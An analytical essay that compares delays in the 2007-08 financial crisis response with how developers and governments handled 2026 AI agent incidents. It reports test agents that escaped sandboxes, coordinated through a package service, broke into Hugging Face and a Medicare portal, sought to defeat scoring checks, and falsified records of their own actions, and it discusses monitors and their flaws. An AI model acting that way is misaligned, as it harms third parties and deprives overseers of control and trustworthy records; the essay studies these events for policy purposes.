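Someone who understands a danger may still decide that intervening would do more harm. Mervyn King made this argument publicly in September 2007, and Fisher and Jeffrey Lacker made similar arguments inside the Fed. Rosenblum writes that many policymakers there preferred "market solutions to market problems" and were strongly averse to softening the failure of financial firms. He calls this a self-imposed barrier, and thinks the idea of doing whatever was necessary had to wait until Bear Stearns. Many members took more than a year to accept it.

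Concern about moral hazard explains the delay well where officials had both the information and the power to act. The Bank of England could have lent against mortgage debt in August 2007, as it did on 19 September. The Fed could have lent to Lehman, if Ball is right about the law, and Paulson's remark about not being "Mr. Bailout" is consistent with this explanation. Rosenblum, who had written on moral hazard, finds the Fed's scruples ironic because it had been "in the moral hazard business" since 1913, when lending to firms in trouble became part of its job.

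The Fed's belief in cleaning up after bubbles, sometimes treated as part of the same restraint, explains why it left the housing boom alone. It doesn't explain why the Fed was slow afterwards, since a policy of cleaning up calls for acting promptly once a bubble bursts. Bernanke did cut interest rates quickly in early 2008. Lower rates had been enough after the dot-com crash of 2001, but that crash had involved much less borrowed money.

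It is hard to tell from a transcript whether an official acted on principle. An official who doubts that a firm is solvent, or who fears Congress, may cite moral hazard because it sounds more dignified. Officials also dropped the principle quickly once the damage became visible, as King did within a week, which suggests that their support for it depended on how bad they expected the damage to be.

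### Officials lacked the tools and the votes

Central banks could lend to banks but could not buy shares in them, and before October 2008 the Treasury had no money to do so either. If the large banks needed capital, only Congress could supply it, and the House refused on 29 September 2008, even after Lehman had failed. On this view, the officials who saw the problem in December 2007 could do little except keep the banks going with loans until voters and their representatives saw it too. Bernanke's claim that the law barred a loan to Lehman also fits this explanation. If he was sincere, the delay in that case came from a gap in the law.

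The study of House votes adds to Swagel's memory as evidence of how Congress would have voted in the spring, but no vote was held, so the outcome remains uncertain.

The table allows a rough check. If legal limits caused the delay, measures that needed no new law should have come quickly and measures that did should have come slowly. The loan to Bear Stearns came four days after the first rumours, while the request for bank capital took 408 days. But Congress gave the Treasury power over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac only 17 days after Paulson asked. The TAF needed no vote outside the Fed, yet the Board did not approve it until 10 December, four months into the freeze, according to the Federal Reserve's *Record of Policy Actions of the Board of Governors*. Legal limits therefore explain the longest delay much better than the others.

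### Officials did a great deal by the standards of the time

The defence of the Fed begins with its interest rate cuts. The Fed's main rate stood at 5.25 percent in early September 2007. The committee cut it by half a point that month and by a quarter point in both October and December, according to the Federal Reserve's *94th Annual Report, 2007*. It then cut the rate by 1.25 points in January, three-quarters of a point in March and a quarter point in April. The cuts totalled 3.25 points in about seven months, while consumer prices were rising fast and before anyone could show that a recession had begun. Two voting members thought the March cut was too aggressive. In the same months, the Fed also created the TAF and began lending to securities dealers.

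Much of what now looks obvious was not in the figures at the time. CNNMoney (2014) reports that Bernanke was certain of a recession only after Lehman collapsed, and that later revisions to the data showed the economy had been weaker than anyone knew. Critics have "the help of 20/20 hindsight", as a reporter on the public radio station WFSU (2014) put it. The transcripts show that Bernanke was already talking on 9 January 2008 about something worse than an ordinary recession. A 2014 New York Times report, quoted by Free Government Information, gives him partial credit, finding that a poor grasp of the problem and a bias towards worrying about inflation held the Fed back at first, but that it acted decisively once the crisis arrived.

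Slate rejects the defence, arguing that construction had collapsed and unemployment was rising by 16 September 2008, so members should have known better from the information they had. The criticism is fair for that one meeting.

A larger difficulty is that Bernanke told colleagues on the 9 January call that the first full point of cuts had "possibly" just about offset the damage from housing and tighter credit (Federal Reserve). If the first point only offset that damage, the 3.25 points of cuts overstate how much help the economy got.

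Lower rates help a weak bank, but slowly. Suppose the bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95 has 30 of short-term borrowing, which becomes 3.25 points cheaper while its income stays the same. It saves just under 1 a year, so it needs more than seven years to recover a loss of 7, and its lenders may leave in a week. The defence therefore shows that the Fed fought a recession vigorously, but it is much less convincing about how the Fed handled the banks' capital.

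### The same charts, different conclusions

People with the same briefings reached different views, which suggests that missing facts were not the only reason officials were slow. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for financial regulation, quotes a columnist who first blamed bad data and bad models, then realized that these do not explain why "other people were able to see the cliff".

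FOMC members already disagreed in December 2007. Rosengren, Yellen, Dennis Lockhart and Frederic Mishkin spoke for a half-point cut and twelve others for a quarter-point cut, according to The Money Illusion's *December 2007, Part 1*. The Federal Reserve (2007) statement records only Rosengren's dissent, since Yellen and Lockhart had no vote that year and Mishkin voted with the majority. Because votes can hide such disagreement, Baerg and Lowe (2018) instead estimate members' positions from what they said in meetings between 2005 and 2008.

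In January 2008 Yellen called the risk of a severe recession and credit crisis "unacceptably high". In March, Fisher and Charles Plosser cast the two votes against the large interest rate cut. Everyone at the 16 September meeting saw Dudley's charts of the investment banks' falling share prices and the cost of insuring their debt. Rosengren said that week's failures would hurt the real economy, and he wanted a quarter-point cut. According to BuzzFeed's *Fed Transcripts Reveal Who Knew 2008 Was Going to Be a Disaster*, Fisher wanted to show "a steady hand", and Thomas Hoenig asked colleagues to "look beyond the immediate crisis" and discuss inflation. Votes rotate among the regional presidents. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee September 16, 2008* show that Fisher and Plosser had a vote that day, while Yellen, Rosengren and Lacker did not.

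These splits count against the idea that nobody could have known, and against the simplest form of the claim that macroeconomics itself blinded the committee. Yellen and Mishkin were academic macroeconomists, and Fisher had been a money manager. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve’s 2008 Meeting Transcripts* reverses Fligstein's argument, suggesting that monetary economists could see the danger because of their training. It lists Yellen, Rosengren, Mishkin, Donald Kohn and Dudley as the five who understood. But Plosser and Lacker were professional economists too, so training does not separate the members who saw the danger from those who did not.

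A member's faith in markets is a better predictor. Fisher and Lacker had objected to easy lending in August 2007, and in August 2008 they were among those most worried about inflation. Plosser wanted the committee to start playing down systemic risk. People who trust firms to protect themselves will think a rescue both less necessary and more harmful, so the same belief can lead them to misread the warning signs and to hold back from acting. Counting words can't separate these two effects.

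The five were less prescient than they can seem. Dudley was a staff briefer without a vote, and in August 2007 he expected no difficulty beyond the following Wednesday. In 2005 Yellen suggested that financial innovation had made housing a more attractive asset. With about seventeen people speaking at every meeting, someone was going to be right whatever happened. If oil had kept rising and wages had followed, commentators would now be praising Fisher. The disagreement does show that the gloomier reading was available and respectable, and that Bernanke heard it every few weeks. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth asks whether a more autocratic chairman, hearing both sides in private and then deciding, would have done better than one who sought consensus, but such a chairman might equally have sided with Fisher.

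Even the members who saw most clearly asked for small steps. On the day after Lehman failed, Rosengren wanted a quarter of a point.

### Three central banks in the same weeks

London, Frankfurt and Washington faced the same freeze in August 2007, and none of them knew which banks held the losses.

| | First extra cash | Main interest rate | View of longer loans to banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | 9 August, €94.8 billion at its target rate | Still 4 percent on 9 August | Moved some lending from one week to three months |
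| Federal Reserve | 9 August, $24 billion | Cut on 18 September | Auctioned 28-day loans from December |
| Bank of England | 19 September, £10 billion announced | – | Refused on 12 September, reversed a week later |

The Bank of England waited 41 days longer than the Fed and the ECB. Its information about the freeze was no worse than theirs, and it needed no new law when it changed its mind. King's argument about moral hazard is the only explanation that fits the difference. The Fed's wait before offering longer loans looks more like a problem of tools, since the ECB could lengthen loans within its usual operations and the Fed had to set up an auction. But the Fed had studied the idea in 2000, so this was not a large obstacle.

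The three places did not differ on capital, which is more revealing than their differences over cash. None of their governments put public money into the banking system as a whole until the autumn of 2008. The officials who blame Congress can't fully explain the delay by American politics, because the British government had a reliable majority and also waited. In February 2008 its ministers got a bank nationalization law through Parliament in a matter of days, yet they did not use the occasion to ask for capital for the other banks. The usual defence, that British banks' losses showed up later or that no country wanted to go first and frighten its own depositors, may be true on both counts.

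The most likely common cause is that officials in all three places thought the worst might be over. *Diagnosing and explaining the global financial crisis*, a study of how the Fed and the ECB explained the crisis, cites a May 2008 speech by Jean-Claude Trichet, the ECB's president, titled "Reflections on the current financial market correction". "Correction" was a mild word for what had happened since August 2007, though a title is weak evidence because central bankers choose reassuring ones.

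### Recognising or deciding

Officials were slow to respond to subprime losses mainly because they were slow to recognise the danger. They had the delinquency figures in March 2007 but drew the wrong conclusion from them for about seven months. Their first measure was aimed at unfair lending, which is why it came before they acknowledged the danger.

The British authorities were slow to decide what to do about Northern Rock, first over the loan and then over public ownership. The Fed was also slow to decide on the TAF. It saw the shortage of cash at once, and neither the law nor concern about moral hazard prevented it from acting, but it hoped that cheaper and more familiar steps would be enough.

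By contrast, the short delay in taking over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was mostly one of recognition. Congress gave Paulson the power to act before he knew whether the companies were solvent, and he spent much of the 39 days between the law and the takeover finding out. The six months between Bear Stearns and Lehman involved delays in both recognition and action. The Fed knew in March that a run could kill a securities firm overnight. It could have widened the collateral it took from dealers at any time, but it waited until the Sunday before Lehman's bankruptcy. By August, however, several Fed policymakers believed that systemic risk had fallen.

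Officials took longest to recognise the shortage of capital, and they did so at different times. Some FOMC members raised it by December 2007, and Treasury staff put it in a memo by April. Geithner, by contrast, told the committee in March that it was "very hard to make the judgment now" that the banking system lacked capital. He added that nothing was more dangerous than feeding worries about its strength, so he may have had doubts that he thought it unwise to voice. At least for the Treasury, the last five months of the 408 days were partly a decision lag. Its staff had correctly diagnosed the shortage in April but thought the danger was passing, so they may not have foreseen that banks would need the capital by September.

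## How developers and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by running code and using tools. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. In June, another OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed for weeks.

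The table dates four cases at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Incident | Event | OpenAI noticed | OpenAI told those affected | Public learned | First containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet from a closed test environment | 26 May | Late May, one team | – | 5 August | 5 July, service they used goes offline |
| Agent enters a Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 14 September, agency starts repairs |
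| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 13 July, Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| Research model gets limited internet access | About 20 September | About 20 September | – | September | About 20 September, OpenAI pauses training |

Other developers had similar cases. Days after the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had compromised three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*, an opinion piece in Thinkable Review. Anthropic did not name the organisations. Meta also said that its models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had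 already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no internet access or contact with other agents. It could download software packages from an internal service that agents had been misusing since the spring.

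On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, until the service worked as a message board. By 26 May agents had used it to reach the internet. At about the same time an OpenAI team noticed both some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

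On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. A week later the agents overloaded the service, and it failed. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had built a new message board and were on the internet again.

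OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the failure on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. But on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. So two weeks before the break-in, people at OpenAI had seen the agents communicating, reaching the internet and moving around the network. Nobody had put these observations together for the people who decided whether to restart the tests. The repairs of 5 and 6 July suggest that those people thought they were dealing with a flaw in one piece of software. They removed shared credentials, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and told its maker about the flaw, but the agents then found other flaws.

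OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". In a July post, OpenAI described a new model that often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside it. Previous models had stopped and returned to the user.

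OpenAI already had a tool that might have caught the attack. It used automated monitors to read the chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem, in many training runs and most internal coding work. It did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved them after the attack, using lessons from the attack, so the monitors it had in early July might have done worse.

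Even so, OpenAI had no good reason to leave the monitors off. It removes some safeguards during such tests because a model that refuses to attack anything can't show how well it attacks. That justifies switching off the filters that block dangerous requests, but not a monitor that only reads what the model has written, since reading does not change the score.

### How the two companies found the same attack

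Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

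OpenAI's agents were still active inside the company's own network on 19 July, when a security alert about unusual activity led staff to an ExploitGym run. By then agents had taken administrator control of a research cluster, and Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

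Hugging Face recognised the attack within five days of the first intrusion into its production systems, although it could see only its own servers. OpenAI had the agents' full logs but took nine days. It traced the attack after an alert about its own network, and it is not obvious how soon it would have done so if the agents had stopped on 13 July.

OpenAI acted faster once it knew about the incident. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models responsible, but on 29 July it found one more version and shut that down too. By then, the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says none of its own customer data was affected.

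### What the investigators said about the causes

The first explanation was that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported this on 29 July, after Hugging Face published its own findings. OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

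METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also revised the account of the agents' motive. It found that they had worked out within hours how to produce the answer to any task, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so they could get round that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

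The remedy depends on why the agents broke in. If they did it to steal answers, a developer could remove the temptation by guarding the answers better. If they did it to get around a check on their conduct, better-guarded answers would make little difference, and adding more checks may give agents more reason to tamper with them. METR found agents researching how to edit or delete records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. This is a particular concern for OpenAI, which now relies heavily on monitors that read such records.

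OpenAI attributed the behaviour to both the model and the test. During training, agents had sometimes earned high scores by using parts of the system that were off limits, which encouraged them to do it again. They also rarely gave up on impossible tasks. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test also ran without the instructions and safeguards OpenAI gives its public products. When OpenAI later added the ones it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. This is encouraging about ChatGPT, but the test conditions explain only part of the behaviour, since some agents had already begun to misuse the package service during training.

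METR disclosed the limits of its outside investigation. OpenAI set the period it covered. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and could not examine the events in May or how OpenAI had responded to them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also says it made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators. The agents' behaviour is well documented despite these limits, but the only account of the 27 June decision to let the test run is OpenAI's own.

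Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the wording of the task encouraged the agents to go beyond it.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare case in parliament on 23 November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then got into the statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data.

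Thinkable Review reports some doubt about whether this was a hack or the agent merely read published information. OpenAI's own email to the agency largely resolves that doubt. According to the email, the model made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, read parts of its program files, and created a small test file on it, which reading a public web page would not do.

The email reached Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach on either country's calendar. The delay is usually given as 84 days, but that counts from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. Another two weeks passed before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

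| Stage | Australian dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not noticed | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The agency had the email but had not confirmed the flaw | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| The agency knew but the prime minister's office did not | 15 to 19 September | 4 |
| The government knew but the public did not | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

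The first delay was in discovering the breach. OpenAI found it only because the attack on Hugging Face led the company to search old records of its agents' activity. Members of parliament suggested to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, that Services Australia might never have found the breach itself, and he accepted this.

The 29 days that followed were a decision lag. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, which is partly reasonable because early reports are often wrong. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Yet a November report in Vietnamese, Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* (2026), lists login data among what the agent retrieved. That report is second-hand and may be mistaken, but if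 it is right, OpenAI's notice was inaccurate even after a month of checking. The agency could have started its repairs in August with much less information than OpenAI eventually sent.

OpenAI also chose a poor way to report the breach. It sent a five-paragraph message to a public inbox for security tips, which the agency checked once a day, so nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

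The government was slow too. The email offered a briefing, but Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Officials' messages show they worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Albanese was justified in complaining that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*), but the government was responsible for 14 of the 97 days before the public found out.

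### Training pauses and new checks

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let this work resume piece by piece. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

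The attack was only part of the reason for the pause. The model mainly responsible for the attack was never meant for release, and OpenAI had already stopped training it on 25 July. The company also said it was slowing down because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks. It told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

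The most useful change was probably a rule that staff need a reason to continue a test after a serious alert, instead of a reason to stop. On 27 June the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test, so it continued. Under the new rule, when the monitors detect a likely breach of an important security limit, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This should shorten the decision lag as long as the monitors work and the staff follow the rule. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

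OpenAI had also begun to put stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet. In another escape in September, a month after OpenAI announced these barriers, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI says it contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models. This time it tested the repairs first, by having teams of agents try to break out. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

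OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open the possibility of routes that are harder to use. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had described flaws from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI therefore relied mostly on its own tests in deciding that it was safe to resume.

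OpenAI is still searching for older cases. In early October it said the search cost more than $500,000 a day and used about 7,000 specialised processors. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Without this search, OpenAI would probably not have found the Medicare breach. The number of organisations notified does not show how serious the other cases were.

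### What governments did

Australia responded to the Medicare case with a task force and a quick review by government agencies. On 29 September OpenAI apologised publicly and agreed to send Kwon to a parliamentary inquiry, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). Altman declined to appear. Kwon opened the hearing in Sydney on 6 October with another apology, and told members the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

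The Australian government was considering a law that would require companies to report security incidents involving AI, and Kwon said OpenAI would support one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". By November, ministers were also considering a new AI safety body and criminal liability for developers that fail to prevent certain offences. They were aiming for 2027. On 1 December, Australia still had no new binding rule.

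In the United States, the Alabama attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August over the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said developers are liable for what they build. Congress had not acted by 18 November, when Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, was still urging it to pass AI safety legislation. She was responding to a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The office's investigators had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in less than 12 hours each, and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. This kind of misuse is a different danger from an agent escaping a test,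 and a law against one would not necessarily reduce the other.

Thinkable Review argues that politicians do not need to understand why agents misbehave, because developers will have to find the solution themselves if the law makes them pay for the harm. This is appealing because legislators would not have to choose between better training and stronger sandboxes. But victims can sue only if they know that they were harmed and by whom. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and Services Australia did not know that it had been attacked. A company that risks prosecution by coming forward also has a reason to search its old records less thoroughly.

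A duty to report would help with this, but only after a company knows about an incident. In the Medicare case, it could have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI spent checking the facts, but not the 54 days before that, when nobody was looking. To shorten that earlier period, the law would also have to require developers to monitor their tests as they run and keep searching the records afterwards, which OpenAI now does voluntarily.

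## Whether early AI incidents can work as warning shots

A warning shot, an early failure that shows a larger danger, does not always lead to useful action. After the freeze of August 2007, the Treasury took 408 days to ask Congress for money to deal with the banks' losses. People may likewise fail to act on an AI incident that is good evidence of a danger, or act on a frightening story when the evidence is weak.

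### Evidence and alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students on their own responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, because most alarms are false, but people still leave when an alarm rings. Yudkowsky argues that they leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by walking out.

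He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the range of human abilities. He predicted that no event would serve as an alarm for it, because people can always interpret an impressive result in two ways. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

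An agent's escape from a sandbox is similarly ambiguous because it is evidence about both the agent and the sandbox. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted, and writes that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI". The distinction is useful, but a weak sandbox explains only how the agents got out, not why about 700 of them joined an attack nobody had asked for or why some falsified their records.

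*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets a stricter standard. To convince people, a model would have to subvert security measures in a way that makes sense only if it is trying to escape and is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The Hugging Face agents subverted many security measures, but they seem to have done so to pass a test. Their behavior is good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably contain their agents, but weaker evidence that an agent would try to stay free of human control.

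### The case that incidents bring action

Four months before the attack, researchers at Chatham House, a British policy institute, argued that only a crisis was likely to break the deadlock over international AI rules. Their paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), uses "focusing events" to mean rare, visible shocks that concentrate harm and weaken the people who normally block change. It attributes the success of the 2008 response to four conditions: the harm fell on all the major economies, the institutions already existed, people understood what was happening, and a few officials had the authority to act.

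This describes October 2008 much better than the year before it. Wilkinson and colleagues say that officials understood well how financial trouble spreads, but in June 2008 the Federal Reserve still had no hard numbers on the run on Bear Stearns. Their example also concerns the response to a disaster, whereas a warning shot has to produce action while the harm is still small.

WannaCry, the malicious software that locked computers around the world in May 2017, is a closer precedent. It infected more than 200,000 machines in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that even a limited crisis can change institutions, though WannaCry produced few international rules because no international body had the job or a plan.

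They therefore want governments to draft agreements in advance. Diplomats had a text on phasing out hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, years before countries were ready to agree on it in 2016. A draft for AI would set out the main duties and leave the details to be settled when a crisis came. The Treasury's memo of April 2008 was a draft of this kind, and it shows the limits of drafting in advance. Having a plan ready did not persuade officials to ask for it, and they had not worked out how to price the assets they meant to buy.

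The incidents of 2026 did get attention. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and campaigns on AI risk, lists a Senate investigation, a proposed ban on superintelligence and a letter from 30 House Democrats with 23 questions for OpenAI. In November, California sued OpenAI and cited the Hugging Face attack, according to iDNES.cz's *Kalifornie žaluje OpenAI. Vývoj nových modelů podle ní ohrožuje veřejnost*. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes a "policy and regulatory whirlwind".

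Much of this activity was investigation and drafting. In late September, Parekh's *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026) found governments mostly debating and waiting. In October, however, the White House's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. A few days later, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during training, but these are voluntary, as Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

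### Why earlier incidents did not land

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists incidents that had drawn little response in the previous nine months. Attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic reported deep in a 244-page document that its model Mythos had escaped a sandbox and posted on public web pages without being told to. The essay suggests that the July attack drew attention partly because the developers had authority and stressed that it mattered.

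Publicity from a developer is not enough to prompt a strong government response, as one of the essay's own examples shows. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state group had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work in several hacking operations. The news made front pages, but Washington responded with only one hearing, which also covered quantum computing. The July attack, by contrast, had a named victim, which called in the police before it knew who was responsible. The agents in that attack also found a previously unknown software flaw.

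Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, is pessimistic even about much larger shocks. In 2021 he had urged colleagues who worry about AI to treat the response to COVID as a practice run. He thought that if governments could not agree even after a pandemic to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, they would not manage the much harder case of AI. Few people have a strong interest in those experiments, whereas AI has enormous commercial backing. By 2022 no global ban on the experiments was in sight.

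Commenters on Soares's post named cases where governments had acted strongly, including the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the work to fix the Y2K computer bug before it did harm. Another commenter had worked on pandemic policy in Britain and found it easy to influence. COVID is also a poor test of Soares's claim, because people disagree about whether a laboratory was involved, and a ban on risky experiments makes most sense to those who think one was. Wilkinson and colleagues, who are more hopeful than Soares, list contested origins among the features that make a crisis unlikely to produce new rules. The causes of AI incidents are also easy to contest, which weakens their case.

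Doubts about the Hugging Face attack appeared within two days. On 23 July Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, linked to a commentary whose title raised the question of whether it was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". The following week Sam Altman was in Washington pressing for a fast release of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

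Others accepted the incident but drew a different lesson from it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, because Hugging Face had been unable to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to investigate the attack. Solving that problem helps victims defend themselves but does little to stop a developer's agents from attacking. Far more experts, agencies and companies were already prepared to work on cybersecurity than on controlling AI agents.

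This fits Holly Elmore's argument in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, writes that her own alarm at talking computers depended on years of thinking about what they would mean. She concludes that an event moves people who have prepared for it, and that several warning shots have already failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening.

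### Mistakes from 2007 that could recur

The Federal Reserve's auctions in the winter of 2007 probably helped narrow the spread between bank lending rates, but they didn't show whether the banks were short of capital. Similarly, closing the route an agent used to reach the internet doesn't explain why the agent was looking for a route. After OpenAI repaired its package service on 5 July, agents were back on the internet within three days.

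After Bear Stearns, officials took calmer markets as evidence that the system was stronger, although the Federal Reserve's own lending had produced much of the calm. Developers could make the same mistake with their repairs. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, but that count doesn't show how many flaws remain. Two teams searching independently would give a better idea. If one finds 100 flaws and the other finds 80, with 40 on both lists, the second team found 40 percent of the first team's flaws. It therefore probably finds about 40 percent of all flaws, which implies a total of about 200. The teams have found 140 of them, leaving about 60. That estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for both teams to find, and an agent may find flaws that people miss.

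Officials in August 2007 remembered the scares of 1987 and 1998, both of which passed within months. The obvious precedent for the next AI incident is now a hacking test whose agents break out of a sandbox, but in October Anthropic disclosed a different kind of case. A model meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form could not load it, so it found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, according to Hoefer. The model didn't need to break into anything, so a monitor that checks only for hacking could have missed this.

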